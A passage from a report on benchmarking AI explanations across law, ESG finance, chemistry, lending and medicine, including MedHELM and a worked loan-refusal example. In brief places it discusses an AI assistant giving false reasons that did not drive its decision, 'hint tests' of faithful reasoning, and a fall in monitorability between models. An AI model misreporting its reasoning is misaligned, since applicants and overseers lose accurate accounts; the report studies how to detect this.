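| Model | Recall | Precision | Sentences selected for each one the students marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 87.8% | 31.4% | 3.52 |
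| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.8% | 48.3% | 1.80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.5% | 47.1% | 1.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53.7% | 57.4% | 0.96 |

A lawyer who must not miss anything might prefer Kimi K3, despite the extra reading. Gemma's selections are much shorter, but they leave out almost half of the reasoning that the students marked. Running Gemma on all the opinions and all five categories cost $1.07, compared with $84.46 for Claude Opus 5.

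Nobody knows how close 76% recall is to the best possible score, because only one student marked each opinion and Franzone and colleagues didn't measure how often two students would agree. Two good lawyers could easily differ over which sentences a decision needed. If a second student would have found only 80% of the first one's sentences, the best models are almost as good as a student at finding them.

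In *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (2024), legal experts marked which sentences in the facts of each case support the outcome and which oppose it, an approach that suits cases with good arguments on both sides. However, the experts could read the ruling before marking the sentences, while the models had to predict the outcome from the facts alone. An expert who knows the outcome may give some facts more importance than they deserved before the ruling.

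A model can also cite the right legal passage and then argue badly from it. *PROSLEX* (Adhikary, 2026) uses 1,623 Indian legal documents to score both the statutes a model selects and the legal validity of the reasons it writes.

AnnoCaseLaw tests whether a model can find a judge's reasons, but it doesn't test the model's own reasons. An earlier version of the paper was mainly about predicting judgments. In that task, a model can highlight the same passage as a student but base its prediction on something else.

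*ESGBench* (George and Saji, 2025) applies a similar idea to finance, with 119 questions about 12 company reports on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, such as carbon emissions and staff diversity. Software wrote the questions and answers, and had to copy a supporting passage for each. George and Saji tested a simple system that searches the reports and has a language model answer from the passages found. Its answers exactly matched the reference answers for 21% of the questions, and 45% of its numerical answers had the right unit and were within 2% of the right figure.

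The search found the right page among its top five results for 70–80% of the questions, so many of the errors probably happened after the system had the evidence. Tables were especially difficult. For example, if a table lists emissions as 1.2 under a heading that specifies millions of tonnes, a system that copies only the number is wrong by a factor of a million.

The benchmark, which George and Saji call explainable, scores the answer and the retrieved pages separately without checking whether the answer follows from those pages. It also doesn't check whether the company's statements are true. If a company falsely reports that its emissions fell by 30%, a system that finds the page and repeats the figure gets full marks, though an investor would learn only what the company claims, not whether it is polluting less.

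In *Advancing ESG Intelligence*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise existing environmental, social and governance (ESG) benchmarks for ambiguous questions written by language models. Their own benchmark uses questions from experts, based on 310 reports, and their system answered 84% correctly. The most advanced level asks for a full report, which has no single right answer, so language models and human experts both rated the results. The correlation between their ratings was 0.551, so one set accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the other, though the researchers call the agreement robust.

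### Atoms that decide a label

Chemistry allows a stricter test because a rule can determine which parts of a molecule matter. In *B-XAIC Dataset*, Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) labelled 50,000 real molecules using seven rules. One rule is based on whether the molecule contains boron, and another on whether it contains any of 480 patterns that cause false alarms in drug screening. The researchers trained models to predict the labels, then checked whether explanation methods highlighted the right atoms.

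They also replaced those atoms with carbon to test whether the main model used them. Its F1 score fell from 99.8% to zero for boron and from 94.0% to 39.6% for the screening patterns. The model may have relied partly on other atoms for the screening patterns, so the answer key is less certain there.

The benchmark scores molecules with and without boron separately. If a molecule contains boron, the score is the probability that the method ranks a boron atom above another atom. If it contains none, no atom matters more than the rest, so the method scores 1 if no atom stands out and 0 if any does. An atom stands out if its score is far outside the range of the middle half of the atoms' scores. The table gives averages over all seven rules.

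| Method | Relevant atoms present | No relevant atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Deconvolution | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |

The methods that were best at finding relevant atoms often highlighted atoms in molecules that had nothing relevant. Integrated Gradients did so for about six in ten of these molecules. A chemist who trusted the highlights could waste months modifying atoms that had no effect on the prediction. Deconvolution looks like a good compromise when atoms are scored, but its score for molecules with nothing relevant fell from 0.79 to 0.38 when Proszewska and colleagues scored the bonds between atoms.

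An explanation method that does well in one field can therefore do poorly in another. Guided Backpropagation ranked first at finding relevant atoms, but Adebayo and colleagues had found that its maps of photographs hardly depended on the model. On chest X-rays, Integrated Gradients was generally worse than Grad-CAM at locating disease. Shapley values are popular for explaining credit decisions, where the reason for a refusal may be something absent, such as a missing payslip. The results for molecules without relevant atoms suggest that banks should test refusals of this kind separately.

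### Choosing a reference answer for loans

The simplest questions have the most certain reference answers. A rule can determine whether a molecule contains boron, but it can't identify every atom that makes a drug toxic. Proszewska and colleagues therefore describe B-XAIC as a unit test: an explanation method should be able to recover a simple rule that a model clearly uses before being tried on harder questions.

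For a loan refusal, experts could mark the facts that they would count against an applicant, as the law students did for court opinions. But as Jacovi and Goldberg warned, this would reward the assistant for agreeing with people. Changing the file, as Kamalov did with patients' records, is a better way to check whether the stated reason was the real one. The bank could replace the factors named in a refusal letter, one at a time and together, with typical values for applicants who were narrowly approved, and see whether the assistant changes its recommendation.

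The bank would need a second test to find out whether the letter is useful. It could give the letters to refused applicants and ask what they would do before applying again. A letter citing "length of residence" might pass the first test, because a longer residence would have changed the decision, but fail the second, because the applicant can only wait.

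## How benchmarks for one use differ from scores for a whole model

Model-level evaluation tests a model apart from any one product and usually combines the results into a general score. Public rankings of models come from this kind of evaluation. A use-case-level benchmark tests a whole system doing one defined job for defined users, against a standard set by that job. A hospital and a bank may have chosen the same foundation model from the same public ranking, but the hospital would learn very little from the bank's tests of its own refusal letters.

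### One model in two jobs

Suppose the hospital uses the model to summarise each patient's stay for the family doctor who takes over their care. The table compares a typical general test with benchmarks that the bank and the hospital might build. The pass marks are invented.

| | General test | Loan refusals | Hospital summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the test | The model with a standard prompt | The model with the bank's instructions, lending rules and letter template | The model with the hospital's instructions, the software that fetches records, and the screen where a doctor approves the summary |
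| Inputs | Public questions, often from exams | Payslips and bank statements, some with pages missing | Weeks of notes full of abbreviations and contradictions |
| Users | None | Applicants and loan officers | Hospital doctors and family doctors |
| Good explanation | Often not scored | Gives the reasons that decided the refusal | Links each statement to the note it came from |
| Serious error | Costs one point, like any other | A false reason | A missing allergy |
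| Pass mark | Usually none, only a rank | True reasons in 90% of letters | No missing allergies in 500 summaries |

A general test can't detect faults outside the model. If the hospital's software fetches another patient's blood tests, the model's summary of them may be perfect and still endanger the patient. The rest of the system can also make up for a weak model. The bank could have software check each reason against the file and block any that didn't affect the decision, so that fewer false reasons would reach its letters.

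The same error rate can be acceptable in one job but not the other. Suppose 97% of the model's statements are right in both jobs, and its errors are independent. A refusal letter with two reasons is then entirely correct 94% of the time, which meets the bank's pass mark. A summary with 30 statements is entirely correct only 40% of the time, so a doctor would have to check every summary.

The quality of an explanation also depends on who reads it, as with fraud investigators and merchants. In *Explanation as Evaluation*, Groth, Cochez and colleagues had two language models rate a sound but deliberately unclear explanation of the likely result of an Alzheimer's drug trial. Both models gave it 3 out of 5 for clarity by default, and 2 when rating it as lay users. The test used one example and no human readers, so it is an illustration rather than strong evidence.

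In *Position*, a paper on the foundations of explainability research, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) reject a single universal benchmark because, they argue, explainability is not a property of the model alone. They say evaluators should state the task, the users and the criteria for success. In one of their examples, a heat map correctly highlights a breast lesion that a radiologist had already found, but it doesn't help the radiologist with the diagnosis or the next step.

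A pass mark also requires a defined use. In an example from Stanford HAI, a team sets its target accuracy and failure thresholds before launch, checks the system against them, and keeps monitoring it afterwards. A developer that doesn't know whether its model will write refusal letters or hospital summaries has no basis for choosing such thresholds.

### What averages hide

Suppose researchers score the explanations of two models in three uses.

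| | Fraud alerts | Loan refusals | Hospital summaries | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Model A has the higher mean and is the better choice for the bank. But if the hospital's pass mark is 0.75, only Model B is acceptable there, so the hospital would be wrong to choose by the mean.

The ranking also depends on the weights. If hospital summaries count for half and the other two uses for a quarter each, Model A's average falls to 0.76 and Model B comes first. Counting wins doesn't solve the problem, because it ignores the size of each difference. Model A beats Model B in two of the three uses, and would do so even if it scored zero on hospital summaries.

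Real explanation scores can vary just as widely. In LExT, Gemma 7B's scores did so between two sets of medical questions. A benchmark that covers several uses should therefore publish the score for each use, or at least the lowest score with the mean.

### What practitioners get from benchmarks

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people about how they use AI benchmarks. Eight worked in research, eight in product roles and three in policy. In all three areas, people used benchmarks to compare models, and a low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it approved. One engineer described a very bad result as a "hammer blow" that could end a project.

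For researchers, beating earlier methods on a benchmark was often success in itself, and one said a paper wouldn't be published otherwise. People in product and policy roles needed to know whether a model was good enough to use. One asked what a buyer should conclude if every model scores 70–80% on a legal benchmark. The answer depends partly on how well lawyers do. If they score 60%, the models are doing very well, but a buyer might still want 95% before relying on them.

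Another engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but is little help in judging which of two people is healthier. Several participants had built their own tests. One developed safety tests because public ones didn't match the company's policies, and rarely reported a single number because improving one measure often made another worse. Another company found no benchmark for the kind of data its customers cared about, so its staff checked outputs by hand.

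These interviews are good evidence of how some practitioners think, but not of how common each view is. Most participants were men, all worked in the United States, and few had decided against using benchmarks. The interviews took place in September 2024 and covered benchmarks in general.

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, 12 had used quantitative measures and four had run user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that practitioners ignore existing measures because nobody has shown that they matter in real work. That is plausible, but the survey doesn't establish it, because some respondents may not have known about the measures.

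### The case for general scores

A developer has to test a model before knowing all the ways customers will use it. General tests make this possible, and their cost is shared among everyone who reads the results. They also use the same questions for every model, so a bank with no testing staff can at least avoid the weakest models.

General scores give buyers some information about a model's ability in a specific area, because models that do well in one area tend to do well in others. Epoch AI, a research group, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension of general capability dominates the data.

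This is the basis for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which can compare models that took different tests. Suppose one model took tests 1 and 2, and another took tests 2 and 3. Their results on test 2 show which model is stronger, and their results on tests 1 and 3 then help to show which of those tests is harder. A model gets a higher index score for doing well on harder tests.

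The correlations probably overstate how useful a general score is to a buyer. Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher when a benchmark's results span many years, because a new model beats a very old one at almost anything. Buyers usually choose among recent models, which differ less. Even if the correlations are not inflated, a correlation of 0.68 means that one ranking accounts for less than half of the variation in another.

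More capable models may also not give better explanations, as the fall in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra suggests. A capability score may help the bank predict how well a model will read payslips, but it is weak evidence that the model will give the true reasons for a refusal.

General models can nevertheless do better in a specialised field than products made for it. Dennstädt's *Medicine*, an article for the German news site heise, describes a study in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic outperformed two specialised clinical systems, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. A product built for a buyer's field therefore isn't necessarily the best choice. But the researchers needed medical tests to discover this, so the result supports buying general models more than relying on general scores.

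### The price of detail

Dividing a test into separate uses leaves fewer cases for each. If a model gets a share p of n randomly chosen cases right, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

At 85% correct, 14,000 cases give a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, and 200 cases give about 5. The same 14,000 cases could therefore be used to measure one broad ability very precisely or 70 separate uses roughly. With 200 cases and a pass mark of 80%, a score of 85% is only just high enough to show that the system is good enough, and halving the margin would take four times as many cases.

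Detecting rare errors takes even more test cases. If a system leaves out an allergy in one summary in 100, a test of 200 summaries has a 13% chance of containing no such error. The hospital could instead include a much larger share of patients with allergies in the test than it usually sees, but it would then have to report that result separately, because the test would no longer reflect its normal mix of patients.

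Using experts makes each case expensive to evaluate. If two doctors each take 20 minutes to check a summary against the patient's notes, 200 summaries take a combined 133 hours. Hardy and colleagues interviewed practitioners, many of whom said the expense deterred them from evaluating models thoroughly by hand.

The most realistic test cases are often private. A hospital can't publish its patients' records, and a company may keep its test secret so that developers don't train models on it. One of the practitioners also made sure that the model providers would not keep the test data or train on it. But when a test is private, outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair or the answer key is right.

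Results from separate private tests are also hard to compare. If one hospital's system scores 92% and another's scores 88%, the second hospital may have harder cases.

Both designs go out of date. General benchmarks stop distinguishing models once most of them score near the maximum. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) reports that this has happened to some benchmarks within months of release. A use-case result can become obsolete even faster, because it applies to one version of a system. If the bank rewrites its instructions or the developer updates the model, the bank has to run the test again. The test also needs new files, because if staff keep adjusting the instructions to fix errors in the same 200, the score will overstate how well the system handles new applicants' files.

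### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and even a precise score is of little use without it. A general "explainability" score lacks construct validity if its formula mainly rewards short explanations, or if a language model grades explanations on how convincing they sound.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes several kinds of evidence for construct validity. The table shows how four of them apply to both designs.

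| Kind of validity | General explainability score | Benchmark for loan refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Content: the test covers all the important parts | Needs every major kind of explanation and audience | Needs self-employed applicants and missing payslips |
| Ecological: the test resembles real use | Hard to judge without a defined use | Real files and the letters applicants receive |
| Predictive: scores forecast later results | Needs results from many products | The bank can compare scores with later complaints and overturned refusals |
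| Discriminant: scores don't follow something else | Fluent writing alone must not raise the score | A well-written letter with a false reason must fail |

The benchmark for the bank's refusal letters is easier to validate than a score for a whole model because its claim is narrower. The bank can check whether a factor named in a letter changes the decision, but no single experiment can establish that a model is explainable in general.

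A test can use data from the right field and still not be valid, as ExplainBench's past loans show. The choice of cases can also limit what a realistic test measures. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator, uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good result doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers. Similarly, if the bank tested only old refusals for which officers had recorded a clear reason, it would leave out the cases hardest to explain.

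Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% came with evidence or arguments for their validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper, and the review included no papers after 2024. The results suggest that many published benchmarks give buyers little reason to trust that they measure what they are named for.

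In BetterBench, Reuel and colleagues scored the overall quality of 24 AI benchmarks on 46 criteria, such as whether experts helped with the design and whether the code is available. A benchmark gets 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each criterion, and they consider an average of 10 reasonably good. The widely used MMLU scored lowest at 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0.

Fourteen of the 24 benchmarks neither repeated their tests on the same model nor reported any uncertainty, so readers can't tell whether a small lead is real. Seventeen had no easy way to reproduce their original results, and four more allowed it only in part.

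A high BetterBench score doesn't mean a benchmark suits a buyer. Reuel and colleagues give clear code documentation the same weight as expert involvement, and they leave construct validity to specialists in each field. They don't claim that specific benchmarks are always better than general ones, since the choice depends on the purpose. But Stanford HAI's summary of the work, *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), lists fitting a benchmark to its situation and use among the main lessons from other fields. It also recommends treating results as one input to a decision.

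### MedHELM

The most ambitious attempt to build a general suite from specific tasks is in medicine. Language models now score about 99% on medical licensing exam questions, but Nigam Shah of Stanford Health Care told Stanford Medicine (2025) that such results do not measure what matters in a clinic. According to Stanford HAI, a review found that only 5% of evaluations of language models in health care used real patient data.

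Shah's team asked 29 clinicians to review a list of tasks a model might do in health care. The final list has 121 tasks in 22 groups, from interpreting test results to scheduling staff. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) reports results for nine models on 37 benchmarks, which cover all the groups but not every task. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini came first, each winning 66% of its comparisons with other models.

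A model's result on a single test could differ greatly from its overall ranking. On one test of clinical decision support, GPT-4o mini scored 0.91, the highest of the nine models, although it won only 37% of its comparisons overall. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.22 on the same test. The overall ranking would have misled a hospital choosing a model for that task.

The suite has 13 tests that require free text, including one on writing discharge summaries. Three language models rate each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the score is the average of all nine ratings. A clear, thorough summary with dangerous mistakes could get a good score. If all three models gave it 2 for accuracy and 5 for completeness and clarity, it would average 4 out of 5.

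This method also complicates comparisons between categories. The models scored 0.74–0.85 on writing clinical notes and 0.53–0.63 on administration. The researchers attribute this gap partly to the models' strength with language. Some of it may also come from the scoring, because judges rated all the note-writing tests, while the administrative tests have fixed answers. The average clarity ratings were at least 4.7 out of 5, which raises every score that includes them.

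*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, compared the judges with clinicians on 56 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, and the clinicians' agreement with one another averaged 0.43. But for clinical notes alone, the judges' agreement was only 0.31, compared with 0.46 among clinicians and 0.45 for a simple measure of overlapping words. The margins of error are very wide, but a hospital that wants summaries of patients' stays has little reason to trust these judges without checking them itself.

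The researchers also compared MedHELM's ranking with general rankings. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from the 86th percentile in general rankings to the 44th in MedHELM, and GPT-4o fell from the 80th to the 56th. They conclude that general results can't reliably predict medical ability. The medical percentiles match the models' ranks among the nine tested, but no rank among nine gives 80 or 86 by the same calculation. The general rankings therefore apparently included a different set of models, which may explain part of each fall.

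Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports a larger gap in BRIDGE, a benchmark from the hospital group Mass General Brigham. Top models can score about 92% on medical exams, but the best score on BRIDGE's clinical tasks was 44.8%. This shows that an exam score is a poor estimate of the score on clinical text. Because the tasks and scoring differ, the gap doesn't measure how much ability a model loses in a hospital.

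MedHELM's detail makes it costly to run, at $805–1,850 per model. For GPT-4o mini, $766 of the $805 went on the judges. Even so, 15 of the 22 groups of tasks have only one benchmark. By the time the paper appeared in January 2026, developers had released models newer than all nine it tested.

The researchers keep 14 of the data sets private, but they let outsiders submit models and publish the results. Outsiders can therefore use the private data for comparison, though they have to trust the answer keys.

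MedHELM is detailed, but it mainly tests models with standard prompts. It doesn't test a hospital's own software or doctors working with it. Its ratings also don't measure whether a model's explanations are faithful, so the hospital would still need to check that each statement in a summary comes from the notes.

### A shared core with modules for each use

The MedHELM team built on HELM, a framework that Stanford researchers developed in 2022 for testing language models in general. A benchmark for explanations could have a similar structure, with a core set of tests for every model and separate modules for uses such as lending and hospital summaries.

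The core might include hint tests. The lending module would use loan files and require the specific reasons that the law demands. The hospital module would delete notes from a patient's record and check that the statements based on them disappear from the summary. Each module would have its own pass mark and a score separate from the core's, since combining the scores would bring back the problem with averages.

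The core is worth running only if its results help predict results in the modules. Researchers could check this on a sample of models. If models that mention hints more often don't give truer reasons for refusals, the bank should ignore the core score, even if it is precise.

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose another compromise: checking an automatic measure against people's performance on each task, much as Doshi-Velez and Kim advised. The bank could run one trial to find out whether explanations with higher comprehensiveness scores help loan officers catch more errors. If so, it could use that score to check minor updates without repeating the trial. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that such measures can't fully replace studies with people. The bank would need a new trial after a major change to the assistant or to the officers' work.

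A buyer can also use general scores to make a shortlist, which is close to what the practitioners in the interviews did. If testing one model takes 133 hours of experts' time, testing 12 takes about 1,600 hours and testing a shortlist of three takes about 400. But the best model for the job may not make the shortlist. GPT-4o mini scored highest on that one test of decision support but was seventh of nine in MedHELM's overall ranking, so a hospital that tested only the top three would have missed it. To reduce this risk, the hospital could run the automatic parts of its own test on all 12 models and reserve its doctors' time for the few that do best.
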